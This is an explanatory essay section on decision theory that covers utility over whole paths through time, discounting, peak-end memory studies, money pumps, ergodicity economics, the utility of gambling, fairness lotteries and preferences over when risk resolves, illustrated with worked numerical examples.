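Before adding a detail to an outcome, a modeller should mark the states in which the new outcome couldn't occur. The modeller should then look for at least two prizes of different value that make sense in every state. Sums of money often work, if the person values each sum the same in every state. If no such prizes exist, the modeller will have to ask the person for her probabilities, because her choices may not reveal them.

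The new utility should also pass a test on gambles that someone could really offer. Suppose the person can take 100 million for certain or a gamble that pays 500 million, 100 million or nothing. If "nothing, after refusing a certain fortune" is worth −10, the two options are equally good whenever the chance of 500 million is eleven times the chance of nothing. She should therefore be indifferent when the gamble has an 11% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and also when those chances are 55% and 5%. If she accepts the first gamble but firmly refuses the second, no single value for that outcome fits both answers, and the new utility fails the test.

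## Ranking whole paths through time

Most of the outcomes so far have been results at a single moment, such as the money Nadia has after a gamble. But if she stays at the bakery, she also lives through the year that leads to the result. Suppose the year ends with $70,000 and the friendship intact. The takings may have climbed steadily from January, or collapsed in spring and recovered in autumn, after a summer in which Nadia expected to lose everything. These two years have the same utility if the outcome records only how things stand on 31 December, but they can have different utilities if the outcome is a path, meaning a sequence of states or experiences through time.

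Expected utility theory applies to paths unchanged. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) explain in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a number to each path as it would to any other outcome. But the numbers for different paths need not be related, and there are many paths. If the bakery can be in any of ten conditions each month, there are a trillion possible paths through a year. Some of the gambles the theorem requires are also hard to imagine, as they were when "nothing" came in two kinds. A complete life includes a childhood, and nobody can offer Nadia a gamble between two childhoods. Modellers therefore usually calculate a path's utility from numbers for its parts.

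### Adding up the dates

Economists usually take the utility of a path to be a discounted sum. If a person consumes c₀ this year, c₁ next year and so on, the formula is

U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + u(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + …

where ρ is the discount rate. At a rate of 5%, a pleasure 20 years away counts for 38% as much as the same pleasure today. Paul Samuelson introduced the model in a five-page article in 1937, and Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms in 1960. Neither claimed that it described people well. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such a sum, and Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute its success to its simplicity and its likeness to compound interest.

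The formula relies mainly on two conditions. Separability over time means that how a person ranks what happens at some dates does not depend on what happens at the others. Stationarity means that postponing two dated outcomes by the same amount does not change which one the person prefers.

Separability resembles the independence axiom but is much harder to defend, because a person lives through every date on a path, while only one branch of a lottery happens. As Frederick and colleagues point out, someone choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant may well care where she ate last night. Samuelson and Koopmans both conceded the point.

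Suppose Nadia is eating out on two consecutive nights and would rather have one Italian and one Thai dinner, in either order, than the same food twice. Let u₁ and u₂ be any utility functions for the two nights. Preferring Italian then Thai to Italian twice means that

u₁(Italian) + u₂(Thai) > u₁(Italian) + u₂(Italian)

so u₂(Thai) is greater than u₂(Italian). Preferring Thai then Italian to Thai twice means that

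u₁(Thai) + u₂(Italian) > u₁(Thai) + u₂(Thai)

so u₂(Italian) is greater than u₂(Thai). No sum fits both preferences, whatever the discount rate.

A function over paths can represent Nadia's preference for variety by assigning a utility of 1 to each varied pair of dinners and 0 to each repeated pair. Suppose that in one lottery, a fair coin picks one restaurant for both nights. In a second lottery, the coin picks the restaurant for the first night, and she goes to the other one on the second. Both lotteries give her an even chance of Italian or Thai food each night, so every additive formula assigns them equal expected utility. The function over paths assigns them expected utilities of 0 and 1. Nadia prefers the second lottery, and her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

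A modeller can still write utility as a sum over dates by including the past in the description of each date, so that "Thai after Italian" and "Thai after Thai" are different dinners. Habit-formation models do this by summarising all past consumption in a single number, z, and letting today's utility depend on both z and today's consumption, c. Without some such restriction, the sum excludes no ranking of paths, because the modeller can assign the utility of the entire path to the last date and zero to every other date.

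People often break stationarity too. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need in the future to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Daniel Read later questioned whether such rates fall with time. In his 2001 study, people discounted less over a two-year period than over its three eight-month parts combined, but the rates for the three parts were about the same. People may instead be less sensitive to the length of long intervals.

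Either way, expected utility over paths still applies, since a person can weight the dates however she likes when she makes a choice. But her ranking may change as the dates approach, so the modeller has to specify when she holds it. The essay *Aggregating utility across time* uses her preferences at the time of the first choice.

### What people want from a sequence

In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Of the 82 who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two, which suggests that earlier dates count for more. But when they had to schedule both dinners a month apart, 57% put the French one second, which suggests the opposite. At least 31 students must have given both answers. The same pattern appeared when "dinner at home" replaced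 the Greek restaurant. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so mentioning it did little more than remind the students that the evenings formed a sequence.

How close together the events are also matters. Forty-eight museum visitors had to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first, but only 52% did when there were 26 weeks in between. If people gave each week a little more weight than the one before, a longer gap should have made them keener to see the aunt first.

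Another test bears directly on separability. Fifty-one museum visitors imagined five Saturday nights, four at home and one at the French restaurant. When choosing between the first and third weekends for the French dinner, 88% chose the third. When both options also included a lobster dinner on the fifth weekend, 51% chose the first. Under separability, the lobster dinner should have made no difference, because it was the same in both options. The percentages imply that at least 20 of the 51 visitors changed their answer. A dislike of week-to-week ups and downs cannot explain this, because a weekend at home separates the two dinners in both options.

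Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people want a sequence to improve and also want the good parts spread out. To measure both, take the enjoyment a person would have had by each weekend if the total were spread evenly, and subtract what she has actually had. A positive difference means that the better part is still to come. The sum of the differences measures improvement, and the sum of their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs, measures unevenness. The table gives each fancy dinner a utility of 1 and uses the formula

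Value = total utility + 0.02 × improvement − 0.2 × unevenness

with weights chosen for illustration.

| Five weekends | Total utility | Improvement | Unevenness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home, home, home | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Home, home, French, home, home | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| French, home, home, home, lobster | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.68 |
| Home, home, French, home, lobster | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.64 |

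The French dinner is better on the third weekend if it is the only treat, but on the first if there is lobster at the end. These values belong to whole sequences, so they could form a utility function over paths. The person's choices between lotteries over sequences would show whether the values are on the right scale.

Frederick and colleagues don't think people are making a mistake when they choose this way, because people who break separability usually stand by their choices when someone points out the pattern. The case of wages is less clear. In a 1991 study by Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman, most people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. They still did after learning that, with some saving, the falling salary would let them spend more every year. If the outcome is a path of spending, they chose the worse option. But they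 may have doubted that they would save, or disliked the idea of a shrinking salary, and then the outcome has to record more than spending.

Other results look less like considered preferences. When Loewenstein and Prelec offered two imaginary coupons for expensive dinners, people with no deadline planned to use them after a median of 2 and 8 weeks. A separate group with a two-year deadline chose medians of 4 and 26 weeks. A deadline only removes options, so it shouldn't make anyone wait longer. It probably changed the interval over which people tried to spread the dinners. Read and Loewenstein found in *Diversification bias* (1995) that people choose more variety when they pick several future items together than when they pick each one just before consuming it. So a modeller could ask Nadia again on the second evening before giving her a utility function with a strong taste for variety.

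### Experience as lived and as remembered

A preference for good endings can also come from memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Another trial began the same way with the other hand, but lasted 30 seconds longer while the water warmed by about one degree. Half the students did the long trial first. They rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. It averaged about 8.4 after 60 seconds in each trial and fell to about 5.7 by the end of the longer one, which was still unpleasant.

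The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one. Of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose it. In a second version without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little influence on their choice. They tended to remember the long trial as less uncomfortable overall, which can't be right, because it included all the discomfort of the short one plus more.

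The choice violates temporal monotonicity, the rule that adding painful moments to the end of an episode can only make it worse. Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice as a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered the option after 60 seconds would choose slowly warming water over a dry towel. They didn't run that test, but no student mentioned an advantage of the long trial that would have made the extra pain worthwhile.

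The psychologists' explanation, known as the peak-end rule, is that people judge a past episode by roughly averaging its worst and last moments, and largely ignore its length. An earlier study by Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found this pattern among colonoscopy patients, who rated their pain every minute. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how bad patients later rated them.

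*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then reported a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Over about five years, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

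The trial is good evidence that a milder ending makes people remember a procedure as less unpleasant, but weaker evidence that they remember more pain as less. The average procedure was less than a minute longer in the modified group, and a rough estimate of total pain (average pain multiplied by average duration) is about 97 for that group and 99 for the other. Patients' memories also correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the final minutes (0.33), and hardly at all with duration (0.10). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled the wider literature and found a large peak-end effect that held up under varied conditions and was stronger than the effect of duration.

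If memory is this unreliable, one response is to stop relying on it. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin propose evaluating an episode by adding up how good or bad it was from moment to moment. They justify the sum with three conditions:

- Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves an episode's value unchanged.
- Making a moment better never makes the episode worse.
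- Replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole episode better.

Given these conditions, an episode's value is the sum over time of its moments' utilities, suitably rescaled. The rescaling is needed because an hour of pain rated 8 may be worse than two hours rated 4, even though both add up to 8. Health economists similarly add up years of life weighted by their quality.

The third condition is again separability, which is more plausible for experiences than for goods. If Nadia's second Thai dinner bores her, the boredom is part of how that evening feels, so her taste for variety is no objection to adding up the evenings. Adding up the moments also makes the long cold-water trial clearly worse than the short one, because it includes 30 more seconds of discomfort.

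But memories are experiences too, so a patient who dreads the memory of a colonoscopy for years, or avoids the next one because of it, might be better off with a slightly longer procedure that has a milder end. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should therefore prolong pain to soften its end. Perrett (1999) replies in *Preferring more pain to less* that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma. The answer depends largely on where the path ends. A sum that stops when the patient leaves the clinic includes the extra minutes of pain but not the benefit of a milder memory, which appears only if the sum covers the following years.

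### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's method could in principle apply to a whole life. The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that this would not fully measure how good the life was. Two very different lives can have the same total of momentary wellbeing. One begins with a deprived childhood and leads through years of struggle to success and a peaceful old age. The other begins in bliss and ends in misery. Most people think the first life is better.

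Giving later years more weight would explain that judgement, but Velleman thought the real reason was how the events are connected. Suppose two people each have ten years of unhappy marriage followed by many happy years. The first learns from the troubles and repairs the marriage, while the second divorces and finds happiness with someone new. The bad years contributed to the first person's later happiness, but for the second they were largely wasted. The two lives can have equally good moments in the same order and still differ in value, so no set of weights on the dates can capture the difference.

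A defender of the sum could reply that the two lives don't really have equal moments, since a person who has overcome hardship also enjoys being proud of it. This is probably true of many actual lives, but Velleman's example stipulates equal totals, and the first life still seems better. The defender could also reply that the cold-water students, too, preferred an episode that ended well, and they were wrong. But the students could give no reason for wanting the extra pain, whereas someone who prefers to repair her marriage can explain why the connection between the years matters to her.

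Adding up utility also causes problems when lives differ in length. *Aggregating utility across time* compares a short life of one stage worth 10 with a long life of eleven stages worth 1 each. The long life wins by 11 to 10, even if each stage is barely tolerable. If the zero of the scale is arbitrary, subtracting 2 from every stage should not change the ranking, but it makes the short life better by 8 to −11. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin can answer this second problem because their scale has a natural zero, where experience is neutral. They must still rank the barely tolerable life above the short one if it is long enough.

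Averaging the stages avoids that result but produces others that are just as odd. Suppose a life has six stages worth 10 each. Adding one miserable stage worth −5 gives an average of about 7.9, while adding three mildly pleasant stages worth 3 each gives about 7.7, so the life with the miserable stage ranks higher. The essay therefore assigns utility to the sequence as a whole, as a measure of how strongly the person prefers it to other sequences. If Nadia would rather have the short, happy life, a utility function over whole lives can represent her preference, unlike Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's sum.

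### Paying to go round in a circle

A drawback of letting people rank whole paths is that, as with redescription, someone caught in the money pump can deny that she has lost anything. She has exchanged "keep A" for "A, then B, then C, then A again, minus a fee", and she may like the second path better. People buy tickets for boat trips that end at the pier where they started, and nobody thinks they have made a mistake.

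The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the person always does what she would actually do in each situation, and 0 to all others. She then maximises expected utility even if she only twitches at random. So von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms alone can't show that someone has goals in any ordinary sense without a further assumption about what her utility function depends on.

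Nobody ever chooses between two full specifications of the rest of her life, which is one reason to reject complete histories as objects of preference, as Jeffrey's theory allows. But histories can still serve as outcomes if a modeller groups together those that differ only in ways Nadia doesn't care about, such as where each grain of flour landed, and treats each group as one outcome.

Grouping histories also shows when the money pump still works. Suppose Nadia lives by the sea in summer and in the city in winter, and pays for both moves every year. She ends each year where she began, but she gets what she wants in each season. Now suppose she has a voucher for a week in Lisbon next August. In one afternoon she swaps it for a week in Rome, swaps Rome for Vienna, and then pays $10 to swap Vienna for Lisbon. If she cares only about where she goes in August and how much money she has, she likes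 this path less than keeping the original voucher, because she gets the same week in Lisbon and has $10 less.

Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh describe increasingly strict conditions on how paths are ranked, each of which gives the utility function more structure. In the table, r is a number for each step from one state to the next, m is a positive multiplier for each step, and v is a number for each state. A state here includes how much money the person has.

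| Condition | Utility of a path | Can she consistently pay for a round trip? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility axioms only | Any number | Yes |
| Memorylessness: the past does not affect how she ranks ways of continuing from the same state | r for the first step, plus m times the utility of the rest | Yes, if she likes the steps enough |
| Additivity | Sum of r over all steps | Yes, if she likes the steps enough |
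| Path-obliviousness: only the first and last states matter | v(last state) − v(first state) | No, if she prefers more money |

Discounted utility is a case of memorylessness in which the multiplier is always 1/(1 + ρ). The money pump argument works only under the strictest condition, path-obliviousness, because then trading back to what she started with changes only how much money she has. That condition is reasonable for an afternoon of swapping vouchers but absurd for a boat trip.

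Even memorylessness depends on what the modeller includes in a state. Nadia's choice of restaurant on her second evening out depends on where she ate the night before, so she violates memorylessness if the state records only the date, but satisfies it if the state also records the previous night's dinner. A modeller who restricts path-dependent preferences must therefore also restrict what goes into a state, just as Broome and Gustafsson restrict which outcomes count as different.

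We can often test whether someone actually likes the circle. If Nadia enjoyed swapping her vouchers, she should be happy to do it again tomorrow for another $10. She should also turn down an offer to undo the afternoon and refund her money. If she takes the refund, a utility function that rewards the round trip is a bad account of what she wants. Shah's all-purpose function can't be tested this way, because the modeller has to know what she would do before writing the function down.

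### Growth along one path of wealth

Most of this lets Nadia decide which features of a path matter. Ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, claims that the path itself determines the right utility function for wealth. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) argues for modelling people as maximising the long-run growth of their wealth.

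Their main example is a fair coin toss that multiplies a gambler's entire wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. On average, one toss increases wealth by 5%, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. Over two tosses, the four equally likely results multiply her wealth by 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36. These multipliers average 1.1025, but three of the four results leave her poorer.

Longer sequences make the contrast extreme. Gamblers who start with $1,000 and play 100 rounds end with about $131,500 on average, but one who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends with about $5. A gambler needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, which has about a 14% chance of happening. A few gamblers who win enormous amounts account for almost all of the average.

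Logarithms show what happens to a typical gambler. Each toss adds either ln 1.5 or ln 0.6 to the logarithm of her wealth, so the expected change per toss is

½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ ln 0.9 ≈ −0.053

Over many tosses, heads and tails come up about equally often, so her actual average change approaches this figure, a loss of about 5% per round. The same figure is the expected change in utility for someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic function. Maximising long-run growth and maximising expected logarithmic utility therefore lead to the same choice.

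When a gamble adds or subtracts fixed sums instead of multiplying wealth, the matching utility function is linear. Peters and Adamou extend the result to other ways wealth can change. In each case they look for a function of wealth whose average change over a long time equals its expected change, a property called ergodicity. If a person's utility function is that function, the two theories agree. On their account, how cautious someone should be depends on how her wealth grows, and personality matters much less than economists usually assume. The same person's apparent utility function should therefore change when her wealth starts to grow in a different way, which can be tested.

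David Meder and colleagues (2021) tested this in Copenhagen by having about twenty people gamble with real money. On one day the gambles added or subtracted sums, and on another they multiplied the participant's wealth in the game. People were more cautious on the multiplicative day, and their estimated utility functions were fairly close to the ones that would maximise growth. This counts against the view that each person has one fixed attitude to risk. But the sample was small, and multiplying wealth can also produce larger swings, which might make people cautious for other reasons.

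Many economists reject the theory behind the prediction. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang objected in 2020 that Peters had misunderstood expected utility theory, which doesn't assume that people repeat a gamble or ever experience its average. The theory is justified by axioms about preferences that apply just as well to a gamble someone takes once. Peters and Adamou write that expected utility maximisers can end up choosing a guaranteed loss of utility over time, but for any finite number of rounds the loss is only likely. Someone whose utility is wealth raised to the power 0.6 gains about 0.6% in expected utility from each toss, so she would choose to play all 100 rounds. She will probably lose nearly everything, but accepting that for a small chance of a fortune is consistent with the axioms.

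Samuelson had made a similar objection decades earlier, when investors knew the growth rule as the Kelly criterion. An option that almost always leaves you with more money isn't necessarily better, because the rare cases where it doesn't may matter more. Most people would refuse a gamble with a 99.9% chance of winning a dollar and a 0.1% chance of losing everything they own.

The growth theorists are right that a gambler can't evaluate a single bet without knowing what surrounds it. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, compares playing the coin toss many times in sequence and in parallel. If the gambler splits her $1,000 into 100 stakes of $10 and bets them all at once, she needs only 45 heads to come out ahead. Her chance of doing so is about 86%, compared with 14% when she plays the rounds one after another, staking all her money each time. Abramowitz argues that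 how the gambler should evaluate a single toss depends on what she expects to happen to her wealth afterwards.

An ordinary utility function over final wealth also distinguishes the two cases, because they lead to different lotteries over final wealth. But a modeller can't find the utility of a series of bets by multiplying the utility of one bet by the number of bets. In *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, Megiddo (2023) considers someone who prefers a sure $400 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Adding up utilities bet by bet implies that she should take the sure $400 every time. But over 100 such choices the sure option pays $40,000, while the gamble pays $50,000 on average and has less than a 2% chance of paying under $40,000. Many people who would take the $400 once would choose the 100 gambles, and a utility function over the total can represent both preferences.

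Growth also doesn't fully explain what people want from wealth. Nadia earns money in order to spend it, but a rule based only on long-run growth would count a fortune she never touches as a success. Logarithmic utility doesn't fit her choices about the bakery very well either. Knowing how her money grows can help a modeller work out which paths of wealth are likely, but how she ranks those paths depends on what she wants the money for and when.

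## When people care about the risk itself and when it resolves

A path records what happens to a person but not what might have happened instead. Suppose Nadia bets $10 on odd and $10 on even on the same spin of a roulette wheel. The wheel has one zero, which counts as neither odd nor even, so she has a 1 in 37 chance of losing both bets and no chance of coming out ahead. The ball lands on 17, so one bet wins, the other loses, and she leaves with the $20 she staked. Her path would have been the same on a wheel without a zero, where she could not have lost money. Gamblers do sometimes place this pair of bets, presumably because they enjoy having money at risk.

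Until 1944, economists regarded this pleasure or displeasure in risk as the main reason people might depart from expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern warned that a "specific utility of gambling" could not "be formulated free of contradiction on this level". In *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004) built the simplest model of the idea and found a contradiction that von Neumann and Morgenstern may have had in mind.

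### One utility for certainty and another for risk

The model ranks all risky options by expected utility, using a function u, but values a sure outcome x by a different function, v. If a person enjoys gambling, u(x) is higher than v(x), and if she dislikes it, u(x) is lower. At the roulette table, let x be the change in Nadia's wealth in dollars, with v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, so that taking part in a gamble is worth a dollar to her whatever the result. Staying away from the table has a value of 0. The pair of bets has a value of

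(36/37)(0 + 1) + (1/37)(−20 + 1) ≈ 0.46

so she bets. Her choice violates stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some level. Staying away guarantees that she keeps her $20, the bets give her only a 36/37 chance of keeping it, and neither option can win her anything.

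A dislike of risk causes the same trouble. To reproduce the usual answers to Allais's problem, Diecidue and colleagues imagine someone with $10,000 in the bank who values a certain gain of x at v(x) = ln[(x + 10,000)/10,000] and a gamble at the expected value of u(x), which is 95% of v(x). She values a certain $1 million at 4.62 and a coin toss between $1.1 million and $1.2 million at 4.52, so she takes the $1 million even though the coin toss would give her at least $100,000 more.

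Any gap between the two functions leads to a violation of stochastic dominance, whatever the numbers. If v(x) is higher than u(x) for some sum x, consider a gamble that almost always pays x and occasionally pays slightly more. The gamble dominates a certain x, but its expected utility can be barely above u(x) and so below v(x), which means the person prefers the certain x. If v(x) is lower than u(x), the person prefers a gamble that almost always pays x and occasionally pays slightly less, even though the certain x dominates it. Stochastic dominance therefore holds only if u and v are the same function, and then the model is ordinary expected utility.

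Someone offered a coin toss between $1.1 million and $1.2 million would surely notice that both prizes beat a certain $1 million, and would take the gamble. But if she otherwise follows the model, her preferences are circular. A coin toss between $0.9 million and $1.6 million has a value of 4.56. She prefers the certain $1 million to this second toss, the second toss to the first, and the first toss to the certain $1 million. Han Bleichrodt and Ulrich Schmidt developed this version of the model in 2002, which gives up transitivity to preserve stochastic dominance.

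Risk can even reverse how people rank outcomes. In a study by Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto, participants preferred death to living with severe impairment after a stroke. But they preferred a gamble with a 75% chance of full recovery and a 25% chance of the impairment to one with a 75% chance of full recovery and a 25% chance of death. When u and v rank outcomes in opposite orders, it isn't clear which outcome is better, so stochastic dominance has no obvious meaning.

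Nadia can reply that she was paying for entertainment. If "kept $20 after a risky spin" is a better outcome than "kept $20 and never played", her choice violates dominance only if we describe the outcomes in money alone. This reply again redescribes the outcomes, and it is believable here because casinos would struggle to attract customers without the thrill of risk. But expected utility theory also requires her to rank a lottery that gives her "kept $20 after a risky spin" for certain, and that lottery is contradictory because a spin that is certain to return her money isn't risky.

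### The mother's coin

Risk can also matter for reasons other than excitement. The best-known example comes from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. The economist Peter Diamond had described the same kind of preference in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which implies that tossing the coin is exactly as good as giving the treat to either child.

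The mother breaks independence. Let D be the outcome in which her daughter gets the treat and S the outcome in which her son does. She is indifferent between D and S. By independence, she should stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with S:

½D + ½S ~ ½S + ½S

The left side is the coin toss and the right side is S, giving the treat to her son. The two should therefore be equally good, but she thinks the toss is better.

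The conflict gets sharper if tossing the coin leaves less of the treat to give. Suppose there is a third child, and the treat is an ice cream that melts a little while the mother looks for a coin. She can give the whole ice cream to the eldest now, or toss for it between the younger two. If she cares only about how much ice cream a child gets, and not which child gets it, giving it to the eldest is better however the coin would land. A mother who values fairness may still prefer the toss, because it gives two children a chance instead of one. She accepts a worse result in every case for the sake of the chances, as Nadia does at the roulette table.

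Even when the path includes the toss, the outcome also has to record the chance each child had. With a two-headed coin, it would still be true that the coin was tossed, it landed heads and the daughter got the treat, but a mother who knew about the coin would see nothing fair about the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that a 50% chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat itself. For example, let a chance p be worth √p to the child who has it. Giving the treat to one child outright is then worth 1 + 0 = 1, and a fair toss is worth √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41 however the coin lands. The toss's expected utility is therefore also 1.41, so the mother's preference for it fits expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether it is better to enrich the outcomes in this way or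 to give up the axiom.

A familiar puzzle is why the mother doesn't toss again. Once the coin lands heads, she can again either give her daughter the treat or toss for it. If she preferred tossing before, she should apparently prefer it now, and after every later toss that favours the daughter. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that tossing again after heads would give the son an overall chance of 3/4, because he would win if either the first or the second toss were tails. With the square-root values, chances of 3/4 and 1/4 are together worth 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37, less than the 1.41 from a single fair toss. Another answer is that the daughter owns the treat once the coin lands in her favour.

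Both answers let the mother's choice depend on a chance that has already passed. Many decision theorists reject this because they think a choice should depend only on what can still happen. But if a fair chance was a benefit, the mother would take it away by ignoring the result, so she has a reason to keep to her plan. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues more generally that if a person values uncertain prospects in their own right, not only for what they may lead to, her behaviour over a series of choices can't show that she is irrational.

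A mother who wants to be fair also has a reason to avoid information until she has committed to which side of the coin stands for which child. If she sees how the coin landed before then, she can no longer use that toss, because assigning the sides would amount to choosing a child.

### The date of the news

The timing of news can matter even when nobody has a decision to make. Suppose Nadia has stayed in the bakery and will end the year with $70,000 if a hotel signs a contract or $20,000 if it doesn't, which she considers equally likely. The hotel can give its answer in June or December, but the money arrives in December either way. Knowing in June would normally help her plan her spending, so suppose also that nothing she does before December depends on the answer. She may still want to hear early to end the suspense, or late to keep hoping.

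An ordinary lottery can't express either wish, because it lists only outcomes and their probabilities. A temporal lottery also specifies when the uncertainty resolves. A one-stage temporal lottery is an ordinary lottery over prizes, a two-stage one is a lottery over one-stage lotteries, and so on. If the hotel answers in June, Nadia is equally likely to learn then that she will get $70,000 or that she will get $20,000. If it answers in December, then in June she is certain to still face an even chance of each amount.

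David Kreps and Evan Porteus published the standard theory of such preferences in 1978. With utilities of 1 for $70,000 and 0 for $20,000, it works backwards in three steps:

1. For each situation Nadia could be in by June, calculate the expected utility of what she then faces. This is 1 or 0 if the hotel has answered, and ½ if it hasn't.
2. Apply an increasing function φ to each of these figures, with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1.
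3. Average the results, using the probability of each June situation.

An answer in June is therefore worth ½φ(1) + ½φ(0) = ½, and an answer in December is worth φ(½). If φ(x) = x², the December answer is worth 0.25, so she wants to know in June. If φ(x) = √x, it is worth about 0.71, so she would rather wait. If φ(x) = x, she doesn't care about the date, and the formula is ordinary expected utility. The formula also covers partial news. Suppose a hint in June will raise the chance of $70,000 to 80% or lower it to 20%, with equal probability, and the full answer follows in December. With φ(x) = x², this is worth ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.34, which is between 0.5 for full news in June and 0.25 for no news until December.

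When a person also consumes something at each date, the same idea gives a recursive formula, which Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, write in essentially this form:

Vₜ = W(cₜ, expected value of Vₜ₊₁)

Here cₜ is consumption at date t, Vₜ is the value of everything from that date on, and W combines the two. If W is linear in its second argument, the formula reduces to expected utility. Kreps and Porteus proved that this is the only case in which the person is always indifferent to when the risk resolves.

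No utility function over payoff paths can represent someone who wants to hear in June. Whenever the hotel answers, the two possible payoff paths are "nothing until December, then $70,000" and "nothing until December, then $20,000", each with probability ½. Their average utility is therefore the same for both dates, whatever utilities a modeller gives them. By contrast, a function over paths could represent Nadia's taste for varied dinners because her two lotteries led to different pairs of dinners.

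Kreps and Porteus keep independence within each stage but drop the rule that a person may multiply the probabilities of a two-stage lottery together and treat it as a one-stage lottery. In effect, they treat the lottery that Nadia holds in June as an outcome, and φ turns its expected utility into the utility of holding it. Her preferences then satisfy expected utility, with the utility function defined over lotteries instead of sums of money.

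### What early news is worth

The curve φ also determines how much Nadia would give up to hear early. With φ(x) = x², an even chance of $70,000 with the answer in December is worth 0.25, and so is a 25% chance with the answer in June. She would therefore give up half her chance of the larger sum for early news she can't use. With φ(x) = x^1.1, the lowest chance she would accept in order to hear in June is about 47%, which is easier to believe.

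Financial economists seldom checked how much early news their models implied people would buy. They had adopted the recursive formula to separate a person's dislike of risk from her reluctance to move consumption between dates. The discounted sum of utilities uses a single number for both. In the version Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin used to separate them, a person prefers early resolution whenever her relative risk aversion is greater than 1 divided by her elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing she is to shift consumption between dates. Typical values are 10 for risk aversion and 1.5 for the elasticity. Since 10 is far more than 1/1.5, a modeller who chooses these values to explain share prices also assumes that the investor strongly prefers early news.

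Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, calculated how strong the preference for early resolution is. They define the timing premium as the largest share of consumption, now and at every later date, that a person would give up to have all its risk resolved next month. She would then learn how much she will consume at every date but couldn't change any of it.

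| How consumption behaves | Relative risk aversion | Elasticity of substitution | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth each month is independent of the month before | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Long-run risk: changes in growth and volatility persist | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Rare disasters, always equally likely | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, with a risk that rises and falls slowly | 3 | 1 | 42% |

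The premium is highest when shocks persist, because bad news then lowers consumption for years. In the long-run risk model, the person would give up 57% of her consumption to remove the risk, and 31% merely to know how it will turn out.

Epstein and colleagues thought it implausible that people would pay premia of 20% to 40% to resolve risk early, though they admitted they were judging by introspection. The obvious reason to pay so much is to escape years of worry, but the recursive formula leaves worry out. Someone who hated waiting would accept a given risk more readily as the date of the answer approached, whereas someone who follows the formula never changes her mind in that way. Many people also choose not to learn the results of tests for serious diseases, even when the information would be useful to them, which suggests that some prefer to stay uncertain.

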